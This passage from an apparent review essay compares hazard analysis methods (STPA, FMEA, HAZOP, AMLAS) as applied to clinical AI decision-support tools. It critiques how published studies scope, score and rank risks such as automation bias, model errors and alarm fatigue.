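Safety engineers have traditionally looked for parts that might fail and tried to stop one failure from causing another. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) points out that accidents also happen when every part does what its designers specified. For example, the sensors on the Mars Polar Lander's legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The software took the signals for a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

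Another example is closer to decision support. The pedals in a university's flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator didn't reproduce the small dip of the nose that pilots notice when an aircraft stops, so they braked harder and longer than necessary. Adding this feedback was a better remedy than blaming the pilots, retraining them or buying stronger pedals. A clinician who seems to trust a tool too much may likewise be reacting to something missing from the screen.

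*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about accidents that are no longer complete. STPA covers both broken parts and unsafe interactions between parts that work.

The method has four steps, which the Henderson case can illustrate. Analysts begin by choosing the losses they want to prevent and the boundary of the system. A loss can be damage to anything a stakeholder values, including a reputation, but the obvious loss in Henderson is injury to the patient. The analysts then identify hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard here is that a patient receives more fluid than her body can clear. Analysts restate each hazard as a safety constraint, in this case that no patient may receive more fluid than her body can clear.

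Next, the analysts draw a control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. In Henderson, the charge nurse instructed Hart, and Hart controlled the infusion. The patient's blood pressure and the catheter below her collarbone were feedback. Each controller also has a process model, a set of beliefs about what it controls, and Hart's process model changed when he saw the catheter.

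In the third step, the analysts ask when each command could cause a hazard. It could do so if clinicians or the AI give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or too short a time. Starting the full volume of fluid for a patient who can't clear it is one unsafe control action, and withholding fluid from a patient who needs it is another.

Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur. A nurse might start the fluid because the record doesn't mention dialysis, because the screen doesn't show that the information is missing, or because the protocol makes no exceptions. The same diagram can include the model, the screen, the protocol and the senior colleague, so the analysts don't have to name one of them as the cause, though they still have to decide which to fix first.

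### Why STPA leaves out probability

Fault tree analysis, an older method, works backwards from an accident and can assign a probability to each step. Leveson and Thomas object that such probabilities make sense only for events that follow a statistical pattern, and that software and people don't follow one. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson calls likelihood impossible to predict with any accuracy. She argues that past records describe past systems, and that organisations usually build a new system because the old one is no longer acceptable. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021) adds that people who use risk matrices overlook hazards nobody can quantify.

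The argument against giving software a probability of failure is weaker for AI than for ordinary programs. A conventional program with a bug will do the same wrong thing whenever the same conditions recur, so it is odd to speak of its chance of failing. But researchers can test a sepsis model and measure the proportion of patients it misses, and they can plant wrong advice and count how often clinicians accept it. Leveson's argument about past records still applies, because both rates may change in another hospital or with another screen, so the figures are worth using only as rough estimates.

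Leveson and Thomas instead suggest setting priorities by having stakeholders rank the losses. Analysts trace every hazard, unsafe action and scenario back to at least one loss, so the results take on the ranking of those losses. This works well when the losses differ greatly, as with a death and a damaged vehicle. In a hospital, most hazards can lead to patient injury if conditions are bad enough, so most will tie for first place. The definition of a hazard makes this worse because it is based on what happens in the worst conditions, not on how often those conditions arise.

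Some analysts therefore add their own ranking method. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) does so for electric aircraft that take off vertically. Others might score scenarios by how well a planned remedy would work, which engineers can at least examine during design. The four standard steps include neither kind of score.

According to Leveson and Thomas, comparisons have shown that STPA finds every scenario the older methods find, along with many others, and costs less. They have a stake in the method, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. Even if they are right, a longer list of scenarios mainly helps designers who are looking for things to fix, and it makes it harder to choose what to fix first.

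### The analysis of computer-aided diagnosis

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, Scientific Reports, July 2026) presents an STPA of software that analyses medical data, proposes a diagnosis and explains it to a clinician. Hagiwara and colleagues wanted to turn the hazards into design rules for the interface, and they built a prototype for diagnosing skin lesions.

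The analysis covered only the interaction between the clinician and the software. It excluded poor data, algorithmic failures and technical matters such as how the imaging equipment captures images. It identified four losses: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment decisions, loss of clinicians' trust in the system, and inaccurate or unreliable diagnoses. It then listed five hazards and the losses each could lead to.

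| Hazard | Patient harm | Delayed or wrong treatment | Lost trust | Inaccurate diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-1: The clinician relies too heavily on the system | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| H-2: The clinician is averse to the algorithm | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| H-3: The system's explanations are inconsistent or unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H-4: Communication between the clinician and the system breaks down | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
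| H-5: The clinician's understanding does not match the system's output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Leveson and Thomas recommend that a hazard describe the whole system, in terms broad enough to cover technical faults, design errors and human behaviour. The hazards in the table do not follow this advice. Leveson and Thomas list "operator is distracted" as a typical mistake because it names a cause, and "clinician relies too heavily" has the same fault. A broader hazard for a skin tool might be "a patient with melanoma goes without treatment". A wrong output and an uncritical clinician would then be two causes of one hazard, and the analysts would have to consider both. With the hazards in the table, a model error can enter the analysis only through a problem between the clinician and the software.

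In the control structure, the clinician is the human controller, who runs the software, asks for clarification, verifies the output and makes the final diagnosis. The software is an automated controller that analyses the data and produces the diagnosis, and a module inside it supplies explanations. The diagram shows the patient, the imaging equipment and the treatment in dotted outlines, only as context, so it leaves out feedback the clinician gets directly from the patient, such as the catheter Hart saw. A doctor can examine a lesion by touch or ask how long it has been there, and these checks may catch errors that no explanation on the screen would reveal.

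Hagiwara and colleagues examined five control actions:

- The system provides a diagnosis.
- The clinician requests clarification.
- The explanation module provides relevant explanations.
- The clinician verifies the diagnosis.
- The clinician makes the final decision, using the output and personal expertise.

They applied STPA's four kinds of unsafe action to these and found 12 unsafe control actions. In UCA-2, the system gives an incorrect or misleading diagnosis, which may reinforce automation bias. UCA-8 covers incomplete or unclear explanations. UCA-10 is a failure to review the output adequately. In UCA-11, the clinician relies on the output without checking the reasoning or considering alternatives. In UCA-12, the clinician makes the opposite error and disregards the advice entirely.

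The analysts used 22 loss scenarios to trace the causes of these actions. They looked for incorrect inputs from clinicians, missing or delayed feedback, mistaken beliefs about what the other party was doing, and flaws in the diagnostic algorithm and the explanations. They then wrote six guidelines and matched each to unsafe control actions and features of the interface. The guidelines address UCA-2 to UCA-12 but not UCA-1. Judging by the usual order of the four questions, UCA-1 is probably the case in which the system gives no diagnosis.

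### From a loss to a feature on the screen

The table below traces one scenario through the analysis. The hazard, the unsafe action and the scenario are matched by the wording of their entries.

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | Harm to the patient |
| Hazard | The clinician's understanding does not match the system's output (H-5) |
| Constraint | The clinician's understanding must align with the output |
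| Control action | The module provides a relevant explanation |
| Unsafe control action | The explanation is incomplete or unclear (UCA-8) |
| Loss scenario | The explanation is technically correct but does not fit the clinician's way of thinking, so the clinician misreads it |
| Guideline | Present explanations in a clear, structured and clinically relevant way (G1) |
| Interface features | Structured explanation panels, simpler visualisations and summaries from a large language model |

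Suppose the software colours the parts of a photograph that most affected its diagnosis. A dermatologist might mistake the coloured area for the outline of the diseased tissue. Neither the software nor the dermatologist has failed in the ordinary sense, and testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem. STPA is good at finding cases like this. Its chain of analysis also gives a designer a reason for each feature.

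The last two rows are the weakest part of the chain. "Clear" is hard to turn into a pass-or-fail test, and Hagiwara and colleagues have not yet tried the panels on clinicians. Their language model also adds a new source of error, because it could summarise an explanation wrongly. Their control structure does not include it among the controllers, and their analysis excluded algorithmic failures. They recognise that clinicians may rely on the short summary without consulting the explanations beneath it. STPA allows analysts to repeat the steps, and a second round would need to include the summary.

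### Why the interface and trust came first

Hagiwara and colleagues sorted the causes they found into algorithmic limitations, limited system resources, gaps in the interface, and clinicians' trust. They prioritized the interface and trust because these "directly influence clinician-AI interaction". They did not estimate how often each cause leads to harm or how severe that harm would be.

Their reason was almost a restatement of their scope. They had set out to study the interaction, so they put causes that act directly on it first. By the same reasoning, a team that studied the model and excluded the interface would have put algorithmic limitations first, because those directly influence the model's output, even if it agreed with them on every fact.

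The earlier invented calculation, which multiplied a model's error rate by the rate at which clinicians accept wrong advice, can show the same effect. If analysts leave the error rate outside the boundary of their analysis, they can only try to lower the acceptance rate, so that becomes the top priority even if halving the error rate would take fewer resources.

The analysis still covered the algorithm despite the exclusion. UCA-2 is a wrong output, the questions used to find loss scenarios mention flaws in diagnostic algorithms, and "algorithmic limitations" is one of the four areas. The analysis identified the algorithm as a source of risk but gave it lower priority because of the scope.

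The scope also affected the remedy. The guideline that covers UCA-2 calls for transparent information about the system's status and reliability, and the matching features are status indicators and a confidence score. A confidence score may help when the model is unsure, but a high score on a wrong answer gives the clinician another reason to agree. A team with the algorithm inside its boundary could have considered retraining the model or stopping it from diagnosing unfamiliar kinds of lesion, which would rank higher in the ISO order of controls.

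The scope that Hagiwara and colleagues chose is defensible. Any analysis needs a boundary, and Leveson and Thomas advise drawing it around the parts that designers can control. Interface designers who receive a finished model from another company may be unable to retrain it, so they should rank the problems they can fix. Hagiwara and colleagues also stated their exclusions and wrote that algorithmic limitations and system constraints remain important for overall safety. Readers can fairly use their ranking as a work plan for an interface team.

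The ranking doesn't show whether a manufacturer should spend additional money on the model or on the interface. Counting the loss scenarios in each area wouldn't settle that either, because analysts can split one cause into several scenarios or merge several into one. The ranking also doesn't place the interface above trust or trust above the interface, and the remedies suggest that the two overlap. Hagiwara and colleagues address trust with reflection prompts, reminders to verify and cues for joint decisions, all of which are interface features.

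### Lost trust as a loss in its own right

In STPA, analysts can list lost trust as a loss, because a loss can involve almost anything stakeholders value. Manufacturers have an interest in keeping clinicians' trust, and patients may suffer if clinicians stop using a helpful tool. But lost trust does not injure anyone by itself, and whether it is bad depends on the tool. Clinicians who stop trusting a model that is wrong in a third of cases are protecting their patients.

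Including lost trust as a loss can change the order of the hazards. Suppose an analyst ranks the five hazards crudely, by counting the losses each can lead to. (Hagiwara and colleagues did not do this.) With all four losses, over-reliance, algorithm aversion and unclear explanations tie at three each, behind the other two hazards at four. Without lost trust, over-reliance and unclear explanations drop to two, while algorithm aversion stays at three, level with the other two hazards. The ranking of over-reliance relative to algorithm aversion should not depend on whether the company minds losing its customers' confidence.

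Counting losses is also unreliable because they overlap. An inaccurate diagnosis can cause the wrong treatment, which can harm the patient, so a single mistake may count as three losses. An analyst could instead rank patient harm first, as Leveson and Thomas's method allows. Four hazards would then tie for first place, and unclear explanations would come last, because Hagiwara and colleagues did not link that hazard directly to patient harm. This ranking may interpret their links too literally, since the wrong treatment can harm patients.

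Hagiwara and colleagues want clinicians to have calibrated trust, and they want the interface to reveal when explanations conflict. But they also worry that such conflicts will introduce doubt and undermine clinicians' confidence. If the doubt is justified, the interface should lower confidence, yet the analysis would record this as a loss. "Clinicians reject advice that would have helped the patient" would describe the danger better, without treating all distrust as harmful.

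### Do the explanations agree?

Hagiwara and colleagues also tested a possible warning signal. Software can explain the same diagnosis by several methods, and they suspected that a clinician could be misled when the methods disagree. The test involved no clinicians. It used AlexNet, a model designed in 2012, and 40 photographs of skin lesions, each either an ordinary mole or a melanoma.

The first comparison used image maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that influenced the diagnosis. One method, Grad-CAM, usually highlights broad regions. The other, integrated gradients, gives each pixel its own score. The researchers applied a fixed threshold to both, so that every part of the image was either marked or unmarked, and then calculated the overlap:

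overlap = area marked by both maps ÷ area marked by at least one map

A score of 1 means the maps are identical, and 0 means they do not overlap. The mean over the 40 images was 0.13, which is the score for two maps of equal size when each shares about 23% of its area with the other. This could be close to chance, depending on how much of the image the maps covered. If each map marked a random 23% of the image, the expected score would also be about 0.13.

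The second comparison used concepts, which are features that people can name, such as uneven colour. Two methods, TCAV and SHAP, each scored how much the concepts mattered to the diagnosis. The researchers compared the two lists of scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no overall alignment. The mean similarity was 0.70, although some images scored below 0.50.

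Hagiwara and colleagues concluded that the concept methods agree more than the image maps do, but the two scores are on different scales. Two equal-sized maps with an overlap score of 0.13 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.23. The gap between 0.23 and 0.70 is still large, but the researchers were also comparing different kinds of explanation, so the result doesn't show that clinicians should trust one kind more.

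Scores of 0.5 or more counted as high agreement and scores of 0.4 or less as low. In the prototype, low agreement can trigger a visual warning, a prompt to reflect or an explanation from the language model. For the image maps, at least four in five images must have scored 0.4 or less, whatever the distribution, because the scores had a mean of 0.13 and a variance of only 0.01. A warning that appears for most patients gives clinicians little help in choosing whom to check, and they may soon learn to ignore it.

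Such uniformly low scores also suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the methods. A map of broad regions and a map of scattered pixels may overlap poorly even on an easy image. Hagiwara and colleagues disagree, reporting that many of the low-scoring images they inspected had ambiguous or complex patterns. This gives their view some support, but in a fair test, someone who didn't know the scores would have judged which images were ambiguous.

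Their worked example has a similar problem. The software labels an unusual mole as a melanoma with high confidence, but the image maps score 0.363 for agreement, which prompts the clinician to look again. That score is below the threshold of 0.4 but nearly three times the average of 0.13. The scenario is also imagined, so the clinician's second look is not evidence that the score changes anyone's behaviour.

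Even perfect agreement would not show that a diagnosis is right, because the explanations all describe what influenced the same model. If that model has learned to associate a ruler in the photograph with melanoma, both maps could mark the ruler exactly. The overlap would be 1, but a harmless mole beside a ruler would still get the wrong diagnosis. A model may also diagnose a melanoma correctly while two methods pick out different parts of the evidence. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and present agreement as one signal among several.

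To find out whether the signal is useful, they would need to compare agreement on the images the model got right with agreement on those it got wrong. They did not report that comparison, and 40 images may be too few for it, since a 10% error rate would give only four errors to study. Trials with clinicians would then be needed to show how they use the score.

### An early-warning system with a wider boundary

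*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a model that predicts late-onset sepsis (sepsis that begins after the first week of life) in premature babies. A hospital in the Netherlands is developing the model and runs it in shadow mode, where it makes predictions but clinicians don't use them for care. Doctors find late-onset sepsis hard to recognise early because its signs resemble those of other conditions, and giving antibiotics too readily also causes harm.

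Rismani and colleagues analysed data collection, model development and clinical use separately, then considered how a problem in one could affect the others. They found nine unsafe control actions in data collection and 12 in each of the other two areas. Of these 33, 21 were in data collection and model development, the areas that most resemble what Hagiwara and colleagues left out. These counts are no better a measure of danger than the earlier ones, but they indicate how many unsafe control actions the boundary of an analysis can exclude before anyone ranks them.

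A study of the interface alone could easily miss one of the data hazards. The training records may contain signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as a test ordered because of that suspicion. A model can learn to detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the baby's illness. It will then perform well on old records but give little warning in real use, when it is supposed to raise the alarm before anyone suspects sepsis. Human behaviour is part of the cause, but the hazard lies in the data, so redesigning the alert would not remove it.

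Rismani and colleagues looked at three actions in clinical use: the doctor ordering a blood test, the doctor diagnosing and prescribing, and the system raising an alarm. Each can be unsafe when too little is done or too much. For example, a doctor can order the test too late or order one the baby doesn't need, and the system can miss a baby at high risk or raise too many alarms.

Several of their scenarios are linked. If the algorithm predicts sepsis too often, or uses a threshold that isn't adjusted for the circumstances, doctors receive many false alarms. They begin to ignore the alerts or switch them off, so the alarm can no longer warn them of a baby who is really ill. A doctor who hears no alarm may also assume that the risk is low. Alerts that give no guidance on what to do make coordination worse.

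This chain is hard to place in just one of the four areas Hagiwara and colleagues used. The excess predictions are an algorithmic limitation, the lack of guidance is an interface gap, and the ignored alarms look like a problem of trust. A team that put trust first might train doctors to respond to every alert, even though the doctors' distrust was a reasonable reaction to a poor algorithm. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more sick babies. The three causes are best treated together, because a team that ranks them separately could focus on the wrong one.

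The control structure can also change with hospital policy. Rismani and colleagues drew two diagrams. When doctors may ignore the system, the doctor is at the top and the alarm is feedback. When doctors must use it, the system is above the doctor because it constrains what the doctor does. The Henderson alert probably fits the second diagram better, given the protocol and the charge nurse's instruction, even though it was only advisory on Liu and Liu's scale.

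This analysis also has no frequencies. Doctors were not using the system, so alarm fatigue is a plausible prediction rather than an observed problem. The analysts based their account of clinical use on a simulated setting and left nurses and parents out of the diagram for simplicity. They stopped before deriving safety requirements for the alert, so they did not have to rank the causes.

### Who draws the diagram

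Rismani and colleagues note that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the result, and that analysts are free to include social causes or omit them. In their study, one lead author carried out each analysis, then checked it against the literature and with experts, and the co-authors reviewed it. To guard against the influence of a single analyst, they suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. For a ranking, the most useful comparison would be between teams that drew different boundaries.

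Few STPA studies of AI decision support have been published so far. Rismani and colleagues knew of only a handful that dealt with AI systems of any kind. Researchers have used the method more in radiotherapy, and the systematic review of hazard analysis in that field includes six STPA studies. Two STPA studies of adaptive radiotherapy, in which staff or machines adjust the treatment to changes in the patient, offer a useful comparison, although both are more about delivering treatment than advising a clinician.

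In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, four medical physicists led the STPA with a clinical team from a large public hospital, mainly two more physicists and two radiation therapists. The clinical team used the machine and helped define the losses, hazards and boundaries. Hagiwara and colleagues describe no similar role for clinicians. A dermatologist helping with those definitions might have objected to leaving out the patient, or asked why lost trust was on the list.

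*Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes an analysis that began before the clinic had treated anyone with the new machine. Four physicists, a physics resident and two dosimetrists, who plan radiation doses, carried out the analysis and asked oncologists and therapists about their safety concerns. None of the team had used this form of treatment before. They continued the analysis through the first year of treatments, adding what they learned from using the machine.

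## Hazard analyses that score failures, deviations and barriers

An STPA produces a list of scenarios but no scores to rank them by. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each step of a process can fail, rate each failure on three scales and multiply the ratings to get a score. They then address the highest-scoring failures first. FMEA is common in radiotherapy. In the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 48 of the 62 studies set a threshold above which a failure counted as high risk.

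### How FMEA ranks a model against its readers

*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) presents an FMEA of a simplified hospital process. A patient has a PET/CT scan, and an AI model marks possible tumours on the images. The model takes no action by itself; physicians interpret the result and choose a treatment.

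The analysts give each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Occurrence (O) runs from under 0.01% of cases to over 5%, and severity (S) from no effect to a catastrophe. The detection score (D) rises as a failure gets harder to notice, and a 10 means that staff catch it in at most a fifth of cases. The product is the risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = O × S × D

The table gives five of their 12 entries. The last column is an addition that leaves out detection.

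| Failure | O | S | D | RPN | O × S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction from a non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 | 24 |
| Wrong prediction from improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| Physicians misread the data through human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 | 30 |
| Physicians misread the data because the AI output is faulty | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 | 60 |
| Wrong treatment decision for lack of decision support | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 | 30 |

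Mercolli and colleagues assume the worst about a model whose robustness, its ability to cope with errors and unusual input, is unknown. This risk ranks first, with twice the score of human error, but only because of its detection score. Physicians may never find out that the model failed to mark a tumour, so the analysts gave this failure the maximum of 10. If the detection scores are left out, the model scores 24 and human error 30. Misreadings caused by faulty AI output, which involve both the model and the reader, then rank first with 60.

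Leaving out detection isn't obviously better, because an error that nobody catches is more dangerous than one a colleague spots. But the other scores are open to question too. The invented model in the earlier calculations was wrong 10% of the time. On this scale it would score 10 for occurrence, which would raise its RPN to 800 and put it first with or without detection. Mercolli and colleagues chose 3 because they assumed that the model would receive the kind of data it was designed for and that nobody would attack it. They also gave the model's failure a severity of 8 and human misreading a 10, although a missed tumour can lead to the same wrong treatment in either case. With a severity of 10 for both, the two would tie at 30 without detection.

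Although the model has the highest score, most of the suggested remedies concern the physicians. Mercolli and colleagues recommend more training, a second person's signature and enough time to read the images, to help physicians catch wrong outputs. If these measures cut the model's detection score from 10 to 3, its RPN would fall to 72 without the model becoming any more reliable. That is well below the original 120 for human error.

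Certification can have a similar effect. Mercolli and colleagues allow a hospital to give a low occurrence score to software certified as a medical device, though they want the hospital to understand the risks first. An occurrence score of 1 would reduce the model's RPN to 80, which is also below the RPN for human error.

### Why multiplying the scores is questionable

The three scales are ordinal, so they rank failures but don't measure the distance between them. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object that such numbers can't validly be multiplied, because a severity of 8 is not twice a severity of 4. In the PET/CT example, moving from 1 to 10 on the occurrence scale multiplies the RPN by ten, but the frequency rises at least 500-fold, from under 0.01% to over 5%.

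The multiplication can produce only 120 different values, so very different risks often share the same RPN. Three of the entries above have an RPN of 120, which can come from 24 combinations of scores. One describes a fairly common failure that staff usually notice, and the other two describe rarer failures that staff notice less often. The same one-point change can also affect two RPNs unequally. Raising the occurrence score from 3 to 4 would add 80 to the RPN of the non-robust model but only 40 to that of human error.

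Mercolli and colleagues concede much of this, calling the scores subjective and questioning whether it makes sense to multiply them. Shebl and colleagues still value FMEA because a team can learn a lot from mapping a process together, but they advise hospitals not to rely on its results alone to set priorities.

They also compared FMEA results with incidents reported on the wards. Two hospital teams had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The hospitals' incident database held 22 relevant reports from three years, and 13 matched failures on the teams' lists. Seven of the other nine concerned omitted doses, which were the most frequently reported problem but appeared on neither team's list. The teams gave most failures a severity score between 5 and 7, whereas every matching report described minor harm or none.

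Twenty-two reports is a small number, and staff don't report everything, so the database is not a true count either. The omission is still worrying because a team can't score a failure it hasn't listed.

Replacing some of the guesses with recorded data can improve the scores. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* (2024) describes how a radiotherapy clinic can estimate occurrence and detection from its own quality-control data. Deliberately introduced errors could provide similar estimates for AI.

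### How far the scorers disagree

An FMEA unrelated to AI provides evidence on disagreement between raters. Lim, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *A Clinical Risk Assessment of a 3D-Printed Patient-Specific Scaffold*, asked 41 dental clinicians to score 13 possible failures of an implant that helps jawbone regrow. Each scale ran from 1 to 5, so the highest possible RPN was 125. Failure to heal because of the patient's own risk factors had the highest mean RPN, 45.7, with a standard deviation of 27.7. Too little soft tissue around the implant came second, at 37.8.

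The gap between the two is 7.9 points. With scores this scattered, the average from a panel of nine, the number in a well-known worked example from radiotherapy, would typically be off by about 9 points:

27.7 ÷ √9 ≈ 9.2

A different group of nine clinicians could easily have reversed the order of the top two. About two-thirds of the 41 people had never taken part in surgery with this kind of implant, which may have widened the spread.

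Lim and colleagues also set the threshold for high priority incorrectly. They added the standard deviation to the highest mean, treated the result of 73.4 as the maximum score and set the threshold at 59. They then reported that both failures exceeded the threshold, although both means were far below it.

Other teams settle on one score through discussion, so readers can't tell how far the members disagreed. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (2026), two physicists scored each failure separately, and the team discussed the differences without recording them. The team examined failures that scored 100 or more further, partly because that cutoff left a manageable number.

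Thresholds and scales vary between hospitals. Three studies in the review *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods* (2025) counted a failure as high risk above an RPN of 65, 150 and 212.5 respectively, and the first scored severity out of 5 instead of 10. In *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign* (2026), which deals with tissue samples that pathologists examine during an operation, the hospital agreed on its own scoring criteria. An RPN of 120 from one hospital is therefore of little use to another.

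Many processes never get a score. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026) describes a six-month trial in which staff in children's hospital care proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses. Lack of time prevented seven of the other 11.

### Recent FMEAs of clinical AI and health data

Language models can quickly lengthen the list of failures. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tried four of them on the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool from MD Anderson Cancer Center. The tool outlines structures on a patient's scan and drafts a radiotherapy plan, which staff must check before treatment. The language models generated 190 failures, of which the researchers removed 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates. The researchers then scored the remaining 79 themselves, none of which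 had been listed in earlier FMEAs of the tool.

Three failures scored above the high-risk threshold of 125, and all three concerned people's roles. The highest-scoring was a user skipping a quality check, assuming the software or a colleague had covered it (360). The other two were staff leaving responsibility to someone else without saying so (256) and nobody having the job of checking the outlines (192). Software errors accounted for 40 of the 79 failures but none of these three.

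Detection again strongly affects the ranking. The three leading failures have detection scores of 8 or 9. Without the detection scores, staff not fully understanding the procedures or training would rank highest of the ten failures that Nair and colleagues list, with 72, and the skipped check would have 40. High detection scores may be almost unavoidable when the failure is that nobody checks, because the people who would have noticed a problem aren't looking.

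An earlier FMEA of the same tool had already listed missing quality checks and attributed them to automation bias. Nair and colleagues counted the skipped check as new because they attributed it to unclear roles. In both accounts, a user skips a check because the software seems to have made it unnecessary. An analyst could therefore classify the event under trust or under organisation, and that choice would again influence the remedy.

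The researchers also discarded the suggestion "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions" as too vague or implausible to use. In Henderson, a nurse was willing to object, and that stopped the standard volume of fluid.

The language models were poor at scoring. Their mean risk priority number was 110, compared with 36 from the experts, mainly because they rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. The two sets of scores had a concordance index of 0.53, meaning that the models and the experts agreed on which of two random failures was riskier about 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Nair and colleagues call this modest agreement, which seems to overstate it. Two groups of users in South Africa found the leading failures plausible but said their own clinics had safeguards against them.

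In a broader study of digital health records, *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*, Waseem, Ul Islam and colleagues (2025) used published studies and expert workshops to score risks to several types of health data. For clinical data, they rated unauthorised access as the most critical risk, with approximate scores of 9 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 6 for detection, which multiply to 432. Data corruption came second with 384 and incorrect data entry third with 240.

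The first two hazards, unauthorised access and data corruption, would have tied at 384 if the experts had scored the severity of unauthorised access 8 instead of 9. Part of that 9 reflects harm to confidentiality, so analysts who counted only injury to patients could well have ranked data corruption first. The severity score for data entry is also debatable. Waseem and colleagues support it with a report that problems between people and computers make up 65% of health IT incidents, but that figure measures frequency rather than severity, and they gave data entry only a 6 for occurrence.

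### The AI Clinician and its four dangerous scenarios

Some analysts start with the algorithm and ask which outputs would be dangerous. The AI Clinician is a research model that suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined this model using Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Engineers using AMLAS derive the model's safety requirements from hazards in the whole system, then collect evidence that the model meets them.

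Doctors don't agree on the right doses in sepsis, so Festor and colleagues defined four decisions that experts considered clearly dangerous and looked for them in intensive care records containing 984,269 decision points.

| Scenario | Decision counted as unsafe | Patients in that condition (decision points) | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
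| B | Maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | No fluid, despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | Maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of excess fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The AI Clinician was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program uses past treatment data to find the choices that lead to the highest total reward. Originally, the reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. Festor and colleagues retrained the model with an added penalty for every decision that fitted one of the four scenarios. They set the penalty at 30 points by trial and error.

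Clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions, about 2.2% of all decisions. (The scenario counts add up to slightly more than 21,489, perhaps because one decision can fit two scenarios.) The original model recommended 20,079 unsafe decisions. The retrained model recommended 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians made, or about 2.6 fewer per 1,000 decisions.

The analysts applied the same penalty in all four scenarios, so they didn't rank one danger above another. But most of the total comes from scenario A, which accounts for nearly three-quarters of the clinicians' unsafe decisions. The retrained model recommended low doses of vasopressors more often. Any dose, even one too small to help the patient, takes a decision out of scenario A, so part of the improvement may come from how the analysts defined the scenario. They did not assess patient outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions.

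Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions were probably sensible. In scenario A, they tended to withhold treatment from patients who were otherwise less ill, and they may have chosen to tolerate a low pressure. The records also include some dying patients. In Henderson, Hart's decision would have counted as unsafe under scenario A if Hart had refused the fluid, nobody had given dopamine and the woman's average pressure had been below 55. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the data omit some of the clinicians' reasons and that a finished system would need more scenarios, such as extra fluid for patients with heart failure.

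The analysis leaves out what doctors do with the advice. It compares treatments that clinicians gave with doses that a model only recommended, and how many of the 18,929 unsafe recommendations would reach patients depends on which ones doctors accept. Festor and colleagues did not examine a screen, an explanation or the time a doctor would have to decide. Hagiwara and colleagues say AMLAS gives minimal attention to human-AI interaction, but the method does include field testing, which Festor and colleagues left for later. Researchers have since tested the AI Clinician's advice on doctors.

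### HAZOP and the diabetes predictor

In a Hazard and Operability study (HAZOP), analysts apply guide words such as "late", "missing" or "incorrect" to each function or flow of information. Engineers use the method in chemical plants, where "too much" might lead a team to ask what happens if a worker adds too much of a chemical. For a clinical prediction, "late" might lead analysts to ask what happens if the prediction arrives after the doctor has chosen a treatment.

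Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, used an adapted version on a tool they are developing for people with type 2 diabetes. The tool predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a related illness, or of an event such as a heart attack, in the next six months. A clinician can consult it as a second opinion during an appointment. Ryan and colleagues wanted to know who was responsible for each task, so they added guide words such as "overloaded" and "misassigned". Five of their entries are below.

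| Item | Guide word | Problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient database | Insufficient | The training data have gaps or represent some patients poorly | The developer checks the data and compensates where possible |
| Prediction | Conflict | A wrong prediction affects the clinical decision | Explanations, follow-up of patients, priority for clinical expertise |
| Prediction | Conflict | A right prediction contradicts the clinician | Explanations, follow-up of patients, priority for clinical expertise |
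| Treatment decision | Incorrect | A wrong prediction leads to the wrong treatment | Discussion with the patient, explanations, priority for clinical expertise |
| Explanation | Insufficient | The explanation adds little insight | Discussion with the patient, priority for clinical expertise |

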